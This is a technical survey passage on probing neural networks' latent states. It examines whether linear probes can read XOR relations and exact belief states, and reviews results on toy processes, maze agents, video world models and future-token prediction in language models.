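Ordinary training may not find even that solution. When the four cases are equally common, neither bit correlates with the XOR, so a least-squares fit gives both bits a weight of zero and outputs 0.5 for every sequence. Slight imbalances in the training data then determine the score. If one case is slightly rarer than the others, the fit gets only that case wrong, and if one is slightly more common, it gets only that case right. Any score from 25% to 75% is compatible with two separately stored bits. Lee and Kondor embedded two random bits in 64 dimensions and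 trained probes to predict whether they matched. A linear probe scored 50.1%, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of activations, scored 100%.

The quadratic probe succeeds because it does the comparison itself. In a test of subject–verb agreement on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, Lee and Kondor applied 30 linear probes to the subject and 30 to the verb, then trained a further classifier on the 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. A linear classifier reached 0.733 to 0.755, and one that could multiply two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.901 to 0.955. But the subject and the verb came from different sentences, so the language model never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agreed; the classifier computed that from the two sets of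 scores.

A linear probe can also succeed when the network has not deliberately stored the relation. The reason is the identity

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

If a third direction carries the product ab, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, a linear probe can read the XOR exactly, with weights of 1, 1 and −2. A single neuron can supply this product, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*). ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Every function of two bits is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab, so any neuron whose response to a depends on b contains a nonzero multiple of ab. Even if the latent state carried only 0.01 × ab, a weight of −200 would recover the XOR, provided that the noise in that direction was much smaller than 0.01.

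| Latent state after b | Linear probes for a and b | Linear probe for a XOR b | Quadratic probe for a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relation | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Both bits, on separate directions | 100% | At most 75% | 100% |
| Both bits and a weak trace of ab | 100% | 100% if noise is low enough | 100% |
| Both bits and a strong direction for the relation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of a, b and their relation, a XOR b, is the XOR of the other two. A network that stored a and the relation on separate directions would therefore have all the information about b, but a linear probe for b would fail.

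Probe accuracy does not distinguish a weak trace of ab from a relation that the network computed for later use. Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly represented if some flat boundary separates the states where it is 0 from those where it is 1. Their stricter standard requires a linear readout to come within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every input. Probe accuracy tests only for weak representation, where the gap between the classes can be so small that the network can't do much with the feature. They prove that for some pairs of weakly represented features, no linear probe can read the AND, even after another layer of neurons has processed them. It therefore makes sense to report both the accuracy and the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each.

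Testing on unseen symbols doesn't rule out that a nonlinear probe is computing the relation itself. If a network stores the earlier and the later symbol in a common format, a probe that multiplies corresponding coordinates can compare any two symbols, including ones absent from its training data. Such formats do occur. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* examines a model trained on the board game Othello. Separate linear probes could read the state of the board, and the weights of all those probes could be computed from one set of vectors for the squares, another for the colours, and a matrix that combined them.

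### XORs in language models

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that such XORs can be read from language models' activations even when they have no apparent use. The main dataset had 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, some true and some false, and 1,500 negated statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks recorded the residual stream of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, on the full stop ending each statement, then trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

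Linear probes for XORs were perfect or very nearly perfect in every case Marks tried, even though a model has no obvious reason to compute the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*". The cases included statements with the name at the end, and random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Marks also subtracted the average state of the negated statements from each negated statement, and the average state of the others from each of the others. A linear probe could no longer read the negation, but it could still read the XOR. If the name and the negation had occupied separate directions, the difference between "Alice" and "Bob" would have been the same with and without "not", and no linear probe could have read the XOR. The difference must therefore have changed with the negation, which amounts to an ab term. That term was fairly weak, since the XOR became visible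 only from about the sixth principal component, while the negation and the name lay along the first and third, which were among the directions in which the states varied most.

This affects ordinary probes too. Suppose b is 0 in all of a probe's training data. Then a and a XOR b have the same label in every example, and the probe may rely on both. When b is 1, they have opposite labels, so if the probe gives them equal weight, they cancel out and its accuracy on a falls to 50%. In the worked task, the researcher can avoid this by training the probe for a on sequences with both values of b. The problem was limited in LLaMA-2-13B. A truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, though one trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones.

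Two replies to the post reported different results. One described a test on a different model, which combined the "Alice" or "Bob" prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Linear probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. The other reported that in Pythia-70m, probe accuracy on the XOR exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. A linear probe can score 75% on an XOR using only the separate directions for the two features, so these results give little sign of an ab term.

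It is still unclear why the XORs are readable, but they may be a by-product of mixing many features in nonlinear layers. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, if the layer is wide enough and few inputs are 1 at once. They suggest that this could explain Marks's findings. In a simplified version, each weight is randomly +1 or −1, and the readout is the average output of the neurons that give a and b the same sign, minus the average output of those that give them opposite signs. If only one bit is 1, half the neurons in each group output 1 and the rest output 0, so the readout is 0. If both bits are 1, the same-sign neurons output 2 or 0, which averages 1, and the opposite-sign neurons all output 0, so the readout is 1. The readout therefore equals ab, the AND of the two bits.

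Chance alone doesn't seem to explain why a probe can read the XOR of the name and the negation in LLaMA-2-13B. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still decode each feature separately, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%. Fabien Roger replied with an experiment on random toy networks, in which the XOR was readable only if the input repeated each feature many times. Trained transformers often repeat features in this way.

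Other explanations involve what the model learned:

- The model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the same attention heads fetch both. This would fit the change in the "Alice"–"Bob" difference.
- The probe may add up weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with ab. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, without being satisfied by it.
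- Some XORs may be useful. Rohin Shah, whose claim Marks had set out to disprove, pointed out that an XOR with "not" could capture the effect of a negation.
- Early layers may compute many combinations before anything determines which ones later layers will need. The XORs would then be a kind of speculative deferred information.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, addresses a related puzzle, which is why ordinary probes transfer as well as they do if XORs are so easy to read. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, three of which were 1 at a time. Each neuron ended up with roughly the same positive weight for some inputs and the same negative weight for the others. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore form four groups. Ignoring the other inputs, their typical outputs are:

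| a | b | A: both weights positive | B₁: only a's positive | B₂: only b's positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can combine these groups into any function of the two bits, including the AND that the network learned, a single input, and the XOR:

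ab = 4A − 4B₁ − 4B₂ + 4C

b = 4A − 4B₁ + (8/3)B₂ − (8/3)C

a XOR b = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C

The largest probe weight is 13.3 for the XOR and 4 for b. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so when a single input and an XOR fit the training data equally well, the probe tends to favor the single input. Newgas notes that some forms of penalty can reverse this preference. A first layer frozen at random weights produced a similar pattern of readouts, so the XOR didn't depend on the network learning this particular circuit.

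In the worked task, a XOR b can be compared with a relation that is irrelevant to the answer. Let c be a third random bit, equal to 1 if the first filler letter is among the first eight of the 16 letters and 0 otherwise. It never affects the answer. Suppose that a, b and c are all decodable during the second filler. If a probe reads a XOR c as easily as a XOR b, then its success on a XOR b is no evidence that the network stored that relation to produce the answer. If the probe needs much smaller weights for a XOR b and finds a much wider gap between the classes, training has probably led the network to represent that relation specifically. The comparison fails if the network has already discarded c, because the probe would then read a XOR c at chance whether or not the network combines its inputs by accident.

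## What do probes find when the correct belief state is known?

Researchers who generate data from a known process can calculate the exact belief state after every prefix and train a probe to predict it. Shai and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with two small processes, Mess3 and Random–Random–XOR. For Mess3, a linear regression recovered the belief state from the last layer of a transformer. Random–Random–XOR is a better test for deferred information, because many of its belief states give the same next-token prediction.

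### Mess3

Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. At every step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who begins with equal odds on the three states and sees an A should update to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) if a B follows.

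Since the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token maps the set of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The copies contain smaller copies, so the beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional latent states and a context of ten tokens. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from its last-layer residual stream to the beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

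This doesn't show that the network kept anything for later, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities already determine the belief. If η_A is the probability of the state whose letter is A, the transition matrices give

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 η_A

and the same holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can solve for the belief, so every perfect predictor must have the belief in its last layer in some form. What the regression adds is that the form is linear. The output head computes the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, as weighted sums of the activations, whereas the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves. A last layer that contained only those weighted sums would have given a bent copy of the triangle.

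### Random–Random–XOR

The second process emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point doesn't know at first which tokens are the XORs and has to infer this from the sequence. Of the 36 possible belief states, there are five in which the observer is certain of the hidden state. In the other 31, the observer is still unsure of the position in the cycle.

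In three of the five certain states, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the token after it. These are the state before a new cycle begins, the state after a first bit of 0, and the state after a first bit of 1. They differ only in how the next two tokens are related. The two tokens are independent before a new cycle, match after a 0, and differ after a 1.

A transformer with the same architecture, trained on this process, gave a different result from the one trained on Mess3. The regression could not recover the belief geometry from any single layer, including the last. It succeeded when Shai and colleagues concatenated the residual streams from all layers at a position. They explain that, in its last layer, the network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

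A comparison of distances between pairs of belief states tested whether the recovered geometry reflected more than next-token predictions. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variance in distances between the recovered points (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The regression was fitted to the true beliefs, which favors them in this comparison. But if the activations had reflected only next-token predictions, the regression could not have separated states with equal predictions when applied to new data.

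The paper reports most of its other checks for Mess3 alone:

| Check | Mess3 | Random–Random–XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry at several checkpoints | Emerges gradually during training | Not reported |
| Regression fitted on 20% of the data, tested on 80% | Error close to that of the full fit | Not reported |
| Belief labels shuffled among the inputs | All points collapse to the centre of the triangle | Not reported |
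| Prediction loss against regression error | Fall together | Fall together |
| Distances between beliefs | Good match | R² = 0.95 |
| Distances between next-token predictions | Good match | R² = 0.31 |

The process is also an easy test of memory in one respect. After the first random bit, the belief state must include that bit, but the bit is the current token, so the residual stream starts with its embedding. After the second bit, the XOR is the next token, so it is needed immediately. The information that has to last is the position in the cycle, which, once a cycle ends, doesn't help with the next two predictions but is needed for the third.

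A transformer can predict without representing the belief state linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with no linear belief geometry, which Rick Goldstein built by hand for the same process.

### What concatenating the layers adds

The residual stream is a running total, so a linear probe that receives every layer can subtract one layer from the next and read what each layer contributed. It can therefore find information that a later layer cancelled. It can also take one part of the belief from the second layer and another from the fourth. It can't multiply activations, so if recovering a belief requires the product of two features, some layer must have computed that product.

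The longer vector also makes it easier to fit noise. Four layers of 64 dimensions give the regression at least 256 inputs, while Random–Random–XOR can produce only 1,046 different strings of one to ten tokens, each with one latent state per layer. If the labels were random, a regression on 256 unrelated inputs would explain about 24% of the variance in 1,046 cases, compared with 6% for a single layer of 64. This effect is too small to produce the close match in the paper, but large enough to make the concatenated fit look better relative to the single layers.

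The problem is negligible in Mess3, because all 88,572 strings of up to ten tokens can occur. Fitting on 20% of the strings worked there, but it would fail on Random–Random–XOR without some penalty on large weights, because only about 209 strings would be available to determine 256 weights. Fitting on 80% of the strings and testing on the rest would be a fairer check.

No attention layer reads all the layers at once, and none reads the last, so it is unclear whether any part of the network could use the concatenated vector. The result therefore supports the claim that the network's layers at each position jointly contain the belief, which Shai and colleagues also conclude from their theory. The result does not show whether a transformer can learn to keep the belief in a single vector.

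### Paths through a star graph

*The Belief State Transformer* tests for such a vector in its own model, whose training objective guarantees one under ideal optimisation. The task is to output the path to a given goal in a star graph. The graph used for probing has two arms, and each full path has five nodes, including the start. The nodes are labelled with random numbers from 1 to 50, and the prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then the start and the goal.

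The researchers trained small multilayer probes on the first hidden state, each to predict the node at one later step. The probes could predict every node from the Belief State Transformer's state, but only part of the path from the state of a forward-only model trained on next-token prediction.

The forward-only result fits the shortcut that such a model learns. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that each node after the first step can be found by looking up a single edge from the node before it. Storing the later nodes in advance would therefore help the model little.

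The probes' success on the Belief State Transformer is harder to interpret. The edge list and the goal are both in the prompt, and together they determine the path. If the state held the whole list, a strong enough probe could work out the path itself. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a simple way to do this, which is to follow the edges back from the goal to the start and then reverse the result. *The Belief State Transformer* also reports probes for the edge list, which recovered more of it from the Belief State Transformer than from the forward-only model. The forward-only model is a poor control because its state lacked more of the list as well as part of the path.

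The order of learning also doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the path. Early in training, the probes could already predict the last nodes of the path, and the nodes near the start became predictable later. A network that worked backward from the goal might learn in this order. But the last nodes would also be easiest to predict for a probe that worked from a stored edge list. The prompt gives the final node, which is the goal. Finding the node before it takes one lookup in the edge list, and finding the first step takes three.

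Some evidence suggests that the network, rather than the probe, works out the first step. The network outputs the correct first step from this state. Finding that node takes the most lookups, so the encoder and output head together can do the hardest part of the computation. A small probe would also struggle to chain three lookups through a shuffled list. The proof that the first step is as hard to learn as parity also applies to probes trained by gradient descent, but it is weak evidence for such short arms, where the parity has only three bits. The same network solved graphs with two arms and 20-node paths, for which the corresponding parity has 18 bits. If small probes recovered the first step there, they would be very unlikely to have worked it out from a stored list.

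A direct control would be to train the same probe on an encoding of the prompt. If the probe failed on the prompt and succeeded on the latent state, the network must have done at least some of the computation needed to find the path. The paper reports no such control. Its results support the claim that the state contains enough information to predict the path. The definition of a belief state requires only that, so a stored edge list would qualify. The results are weaker evidence that the network had already found the path.

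### Where learned states depart from exact beliefs

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas an attention layer adds up the contributions of all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* argues that this mismatch shapes what transformers learn. The paper derives the approximation an attention layer can compute and uses it to predict the geometry of the intermediate states, which differs from that of the exact beliefs.

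*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traces such an approximation in 45 networks with about 4,000 parameters each. Every item in the data has a sign, plus or minus, and consists of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, shows the sign. The other two, the children, each show it correctly with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the set of symbols in use. Suppose p is 0.8 and the parent hasn't appeared yet. One plus child makes the odds of a plus parent 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. If the children disagree, the odds are even. In log-odds, the exact belief before the parent appears is therefore −2λ, −λ, 0, λ or 2λ, where λ = log(p/(1 − p)).

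The networks' attention roughly averaged the tokens it received, so one plus child and two plus children gave the same value along the direction that encodes the evidence. Just after attention, the belief along this direction had only three values, for plus, minus and undecided.

The final normalisation step, which rescales each latent state to a standard size, restored the count. Each state also contains a vector for the variables seen so far, and the average of two such vectors is shorter than one alone. Normalisation therefore scaled the state up more after two tokens than after one, which also amplified the evidence.

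To read the exact log-odds after attention, a probe would have to increase its output for a second plus child and decrease it for a second minus child. A linear probe can't do this from separate directions for the sign and the count, for the same reason it can't compute an XOR from two separate bits. A probe that could multiply the sign by the count would succeed. A researcher who used only a linear probe at that point would underestimate the belief that the network later outputs.

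The approximation became worse on cases missing from training. For one set of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the parent after both children. The log-odds were still correct after one child, but fell short of 2λ after two matching children. The latent state shrank by only 67% as much as with the other sets of symbols, so normalisation amplified the evidence too little. The direction did function as a belief, since shifting the state along it changed the predictions for the parent and the unseen child together, as Bayes' rule requires.

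Outputs can follow the exact calculation closely even if the intermediate states don't. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to track the state of a hidden Markov model. The entropy of its output followed the exact value for the first 20 steps, with slightly larger errors early on, and stayed close on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training. However, very different beliefs can have the same entropy, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2).

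A network can also keep more information than it needs for its next prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* includes a test similar to Random–Random–XOR. In this test, a random walker must reach a fixed point on a grid after 20 steps. At three positions, obstacles leave only up and down as legal moves, so the next step has the same distribution at all three. Their longer futures differ because only one of them is the endpoint.

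The transformers kept the three positions apart just after attention. The researchers also reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the walker's average displacement and the logarithm of the time. Across the variants of the task, these two quantities explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations, so the activations at that stage contained little else. Later layers converted these activations into the next-step prediction.

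This belief is unusually easy for a transformer to compute. The walker's position is the sum of its moves, and an attention layer that averages the moves needs almost no further computation to find it.

If several independent processes generate the data, a network can represent a belief about each one separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers do this, with a subspace for each process that is nearly perpendicular to the others. Two processes with three states each have nine joint states, so their joint belief has eight free dimensions, but two separate beliefs need only four. The joint probabilities are products of the separate ones, not linear functions of them, so a linear probe for the joint belief could do badly on a network that has all the information.

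### Beliefs in text and poker

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) compared a transformer with an exact belief on text that reads more or less like ordinary English. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and, at every token, pushed its activations in one of eight directions belonging to unrelated features. The active direction moved randomly around a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switching to a neighbor. Jerpelea knew this process and could compute the language model's token probabilities under each direction, so Bayes' rule gave the exact belief about which direction was active.

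A 110-million-parameter student model learned from the text alone. A linear probe on its best layer explained 49% of the variance in the exact beliefs. The probe's most probable direction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact observer and 12.5% for guessing. Part of the gap may be because the student had to infer the writer's probabilities from examples, while the exact observer already had them.

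Jerpelea also trained a student on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. On the original documents, a probe on this second student explained 41% of the variance, so most of the first student's 49% required only recognising the current direction from the words. The two students scored the same on the part of each document before the first jump, where knowledge of the ring can't help. The remaining 8 points are therefore better evidence that the first student had learned how the hidden variable changes.

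Averages of the latent states for each direction also seemed to lie on a ring, but Jerpelea found that this could be an artifact. Just after a jump, the latent state may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbor, and this pulls the averages for neighboring directions together. Using only the tokens before the first jump removed the ring from the two main axes of variation. A ring in the correct order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The correct order had no such advantage in the control students.

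Poker is a less exact comparison. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on over two million simulated hands. They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%, with the best results in the earliest layers. But the visible cards determine the rank, so the test involves no uncertainty, and the probe, rather than the model, could have done much of the combining of cards.

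Kamel and colleagues then hid the other players' cards and probed for the first player's chance of winning. A two-layer probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, so they explained about 35% of the variance. An appendix to the paper proves that the probability of any future event is a linear function of the exact belief about the game. If the latent state contained that belief in linear form, a linear probe should have been enough to read the chance of winning. A closer test would compare the latent state with the correct probabilities for the opponents' hidden cards, given their bets, because many different sets of those probabilities can give the same chance of winning.

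## What do probes find in agents and language models?

Nobody can calculate the full belief state for a realistic 3D maze or a short story. Researchers can still probe for particular facts about the past or future, but they need to compare the result with how well a probe could guess those facts from the current image or visible text alone. Only a score above that baseline suggests that the network's latent state adds information. Most of these studies probe for single items, such as an object's position, rather than for a relation between an earlier and a later input.

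### Recurrent networks in mazes

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, trained recurrent networks on first-person video from simulated 3D environments, in which the agent moved at random. They compared three training objectives:

- *Frame prediction*: the network outputs the next image.
- *Contrastive predictive coding*: the network learns to tell the true future image from a randomly chosen one.
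- *Contrastive predictive coding with actions*: the network also receives the actions that lead up to the future image.

They then froze each network and trained multilayer probes to predict where the agent was, where it had been, and where the objects were. They scored the probes by classification loss (lower is better). Training with a longer prediction horizon lowered the loss considerably. On hilly terrain, contrastive training with actions gave a loss of 3.35 for the agent's position and direction when the network only had to recognise the next image, and 1.59 when it had to recognise images up to 30 steps ahead. Frame prediction gave 1.83. But position is a weak test of memory, because the current image often shows where the agent is, and the probe also received the agent's starting position.

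Objects that have gone out of view are a better test. When the objects' positions changed at random between episodes, the networks' states seemed to contain almost no information about them, whatever the training objective. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on later images, so they built two versions of a small room. Touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point in one version and did nothing in the other.

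| Training objective | Loss for object positions, inert objects | Loss for object positions, teleporting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Contrastive, up to 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Contrastive with actions, up to 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 |

The probe could locate inert objects only while they were in view, but it could locate teleporting objects even after the agent had turned away. A belief state would have to keep the positions of both kinds of object, since they determine what the agent will see when it turns back. The networks kept them only when forgetting them caused large prediction errors, as one would expect from training that reaches a low but imperfect average loss.

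Guo and colleagues also tested whether the states reflected uncertainty. In a grid world, the agent could see only the five-by-five square around it. At first, the probe spread its probability over many positions, excluding those that the agent's past moves had made impossible. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32 of one episode, the probe's prediction narrowed to three neighbouring positions, and about 20 steps later to one. To support these predictions, the state had to combine earlier moves with later observations, so the information it held was closer to a relation than to a single item. Another demonstration used two hallways that looked the same until the agent neared the exit. The probe's predictions did not distinguish between the hallways until the agent could see out. This is weaker evidence, because the predictions would also be uncertain if the state contained no information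 about the hallway.

Lambrechts and colleagues used some environments simple enough for them to calculate the exact belief state, including a T-maze with a 50-step corridor. They trained recurrent agents to estimate the future reward for each action, then estimated the mutual information between the agents' latent states and the exact beliefs. Their estimator is a neural network that gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

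This maze has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, which makes 102 states. If an agent visits them equally often, a perfect memory contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Most of those bits are not deferred information. The agent's position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, and it affects the current output, because the agent discounts the treasure by 2% for each step it still has to walk. Only the cue, which is worth 1 bit, makes no difference until the junction. An agent that tracked its position but forgot the cue could therefore reach 5.67 bits. Writing h for the latent state,

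I(h; position, cue) = I(h; position) + I(h; cue | position) ≤ 5.67 + I(h; cue | position)

so a total of 6.5 bits requires at least 0.8 bits about the cue. In a corridor of 100 steps, the best agents reached about 7.0 bits, and position alone could supply 6.66, which guarantees only 0.3 bits about the cue. The agents' behaviour is clearer evidence here. A recurrent agent can't reliably turn the right way unless its state contains the cue, because nothing in the corridor or at the junction repeats it.

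Lambrechts and colleagues then added random walks that had no effect on the reward, and gave the agents a noisy reading of them at every step. During training, the agents' states gained information about the maze and lost information about the walks. Both trends continued long after the agents had learned to act optimally. With four random walks, the states still held more information about the walks than about the maze, because the walks have much higher entropy. Each new reading supplies some of that information, so not all of it had to come from memory. The decline in information about the walks fits the theory that a network trained to act can drop information that a network trained to predict its observations would have to keep.

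The Memory Maze benchmark requires an agent to remember much more than one bit. The agent walks through a randomly generated maze containing several coloured objects, and the border of its image shows the colour of the object to find next. An object's position is therefore deferred information until the border takes on its colour. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) trained recurrent networks on recordings of such walks to predict images, then probed the networks' states for the walls and the objects. They scored only the second half of each 1,000-step walk, when the network had had time to see the maze. Their probe had four hidden layers because a linear probe was too weak to extract the layout.

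| What the prediction uses | Walls, 9×9 maze (% correct) | Walls, 15×15 maze (% correct) | Objects, 9×9 maze (squared error) | Objects, 15×15 maze (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average maze | 80.8 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| The current image | 84.1 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| The best recurrent network's state | 94.0 | 80.5 | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| A network trained on the answers themselves | 99.7 | 88.5 | 0.3 | 9.2 |

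The 80.5% accuracy for the walls of the large maze is only 1.8 points higher than that of a probe on the current image. The last row shows roughly how much a similar network can remember when trained for exactly this purpose. For walls, the best recurrent network closed 63% of the gap between the current-image probe and that row in the small maze, but only 18% in the large one. For objects, it closed 65% in the small maze and 48% in the large one. A probe on an untrained network did only marginally better than the average-maze baseline.

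The length of training segments also affected the score. When Pasukonis and colleagues reset the network's state to zero every 48 steps during training, its score for the walls of the small maze fell from 94.0% to 89.0%.

They also tested whether the missing information would have been useful. They added an additional training objective that required agents to predict the objects' positions from their latent states. In an 11×11 maze, this raised the average number of objects an agent found per episode from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a human player's 44.3. In the 9×9 maze, where the agent was already close to the maximum, it made almost no difference.

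The object probes predicted each object's position relative to the agent, which depends on where the object is and how the agent has moved since seeing it. The probes also received the agent's current position and direction, so they could calculate the relative position if the network stored only a fixed location for each object. The network itself therefore did not have to relate earlier inputs to later ones.

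### Learned simulators and hidden objects

In 2026, researchers applied the same methods to larger networks that simulate an environment or predict video. The results depend heavily on whether the target is visible. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two simulators of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS's transformer explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position, but a probe on its image encoder, which processes one frame at a time, already explained 83%. For the paddle's position and the score, a probe on the raw pixels was almost perfect. These probes show that the simulators represent the current scene, but don't test memory. The ball's velocity would have been a better test of memory, since no single frame shows it.

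In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested FloWM separately on visible and hidden objects. FloWM simulates a room in which coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. It receives 70 camera images, then predicts the next 70 steps from the agent's actions alone. Its memory is a grid of features that represents the floor around the agent. At every step, the model shifts copies of this grid at five built-in velocities (standing still, and one cell in each of four directions).

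The probes had to predict the exact cell of each block, which a random guess would get right less than 0.1% of the time. For blocks outside the camera's field of view, a large convolutional probe given the whole grid was right 89% of the time, compared with 66% for a linear probe given the features of one cell at a time. For blocks inside the field of view, both probes scored about 96%, even though the model received no images during this phase. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the higher scores to FloWM rendering its predicted images and writing them back into its memory. They recommend scoring hidden objects separately, because the scores for objects in view also depend on this rendering.

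A hidden block's position relative to the agent is close to a true relation variable, because it depends on where the block was, how it was moving, and how the agent has moved since. Unlike the Memory Maze probes, these probes did not receive the agent's position separately, so the memory itself had to reflect the agent's later movements. But FloWM's designers built much of this calculation into the model by making it shift the grid at fixed velocities. None of those velocities covers diagonal movement, and when blocks moved diagonally, the convolutional probe found only 3.5% of the hidden ones. After further training on such blocks, it found 11%.

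V-JEPA 2, a general video model, has no such built-in rules. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into latent vectors, and its predictor fills in the vectors for the hidden parts. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered pairs of videos that differ only in a hidden region, where a ball is either still present or gone. They checked whether the predictor's output for that region was closer to the encoder's vectors for the video with the ball or the one without it.

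Just after a moving ball disappeared, the output of one version of V-JEPA 2 was closer to "present" in 92% of scenes, but 0.27 seconds later this was true in none of them. The same version did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41% of scenes from about half a second on, compared with at most 7% in the control without a ball. But copying the last visible vectors scored 97% to 98%, so the predictor lost some of the information it received.

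Even when the score was zero, the output for the moving ball still differed measurably from the output for scenes that had never contained a ball, though it was closer to "gone" than to "present". When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the video, as in the model's original training, this version kept the moving ball longer, for 1.1 seconds, but two other sizes of the model still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

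For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder could still tell whether the box contained it, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00. But half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. Whether V-JEPA 2 appears to remember hidden objects therefore depends on which component a researcher probes.

If the closed box moves, the ball's position depends on both the ball entering the box and the box later moving. V-JEPA 2 did not keep track of the ball in this case. Neither did Cosmos, a video model that predicts one token at a time, although it could keep track of a stationary hidden object for over two seconds. Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic videos of balls in boxes. Its score for balls in boxes rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and it still correctly answered "absent" for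 boxes that had never contained a ball. The architecture could therefore represent the relation between the two events, but the original training had not produced that ability.

### Future tokens in language models

Text has no hidden room or maze to probe for, so researchers often use later tokens as the target. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on TinyStories, a set of 2.7 million synthetic children's stories, using a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. They froze each model and trained 20 linear probes on its final latent states, one for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. They reported each probe's loss relative to the loss of a probe on an ordinary next-token model.

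| Training objective | One token ahead | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Next-Latent Prediction | About the same as next-token training | Best of all the objectives at 20 tokens |
| Joint prediction of several tokens | Clearly worse | Gets sharply worse with distance |
| Separate prediction of several tokens | Clearly worse | Gets sharply worse with distance |
| Belief State Transformer | Clearly worse | Less accurate than Next-Latent Prediction at long range |

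Next-Latent Prediction did best at long range even when its dynamics model was trained to predict only one step ahead. Teoh and colleagues suggest this is because each latent state has to help predict the next, which has to help predict the one after that. The part of the objective that compares latent states seemed to matter most. With one-step training, using that part alone gave better predictions 20 tokens ahead than the full objective, which also compares token probabilities.

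Multi-token training gave somewhat different results on web text. *LightMTP* (2026) describes linear probes for the same 20 distances, with up to two million positions per distance, 80% for training and the rest for testing. Probes on all the multi-token models predicted future tokens better than probes on the next-token model, though they were often somewhat worse at predicting the next token. The TinyStories results also showed worse prediction of the next token, but not the improvement on later ones. The studies used different models, text and scores, so the cause of this difference is hard to identify. *LightMTP* measures how often the probe's top guess is right, while Teoh and colleagues' loss depends on the probability the probe gives the correct token.

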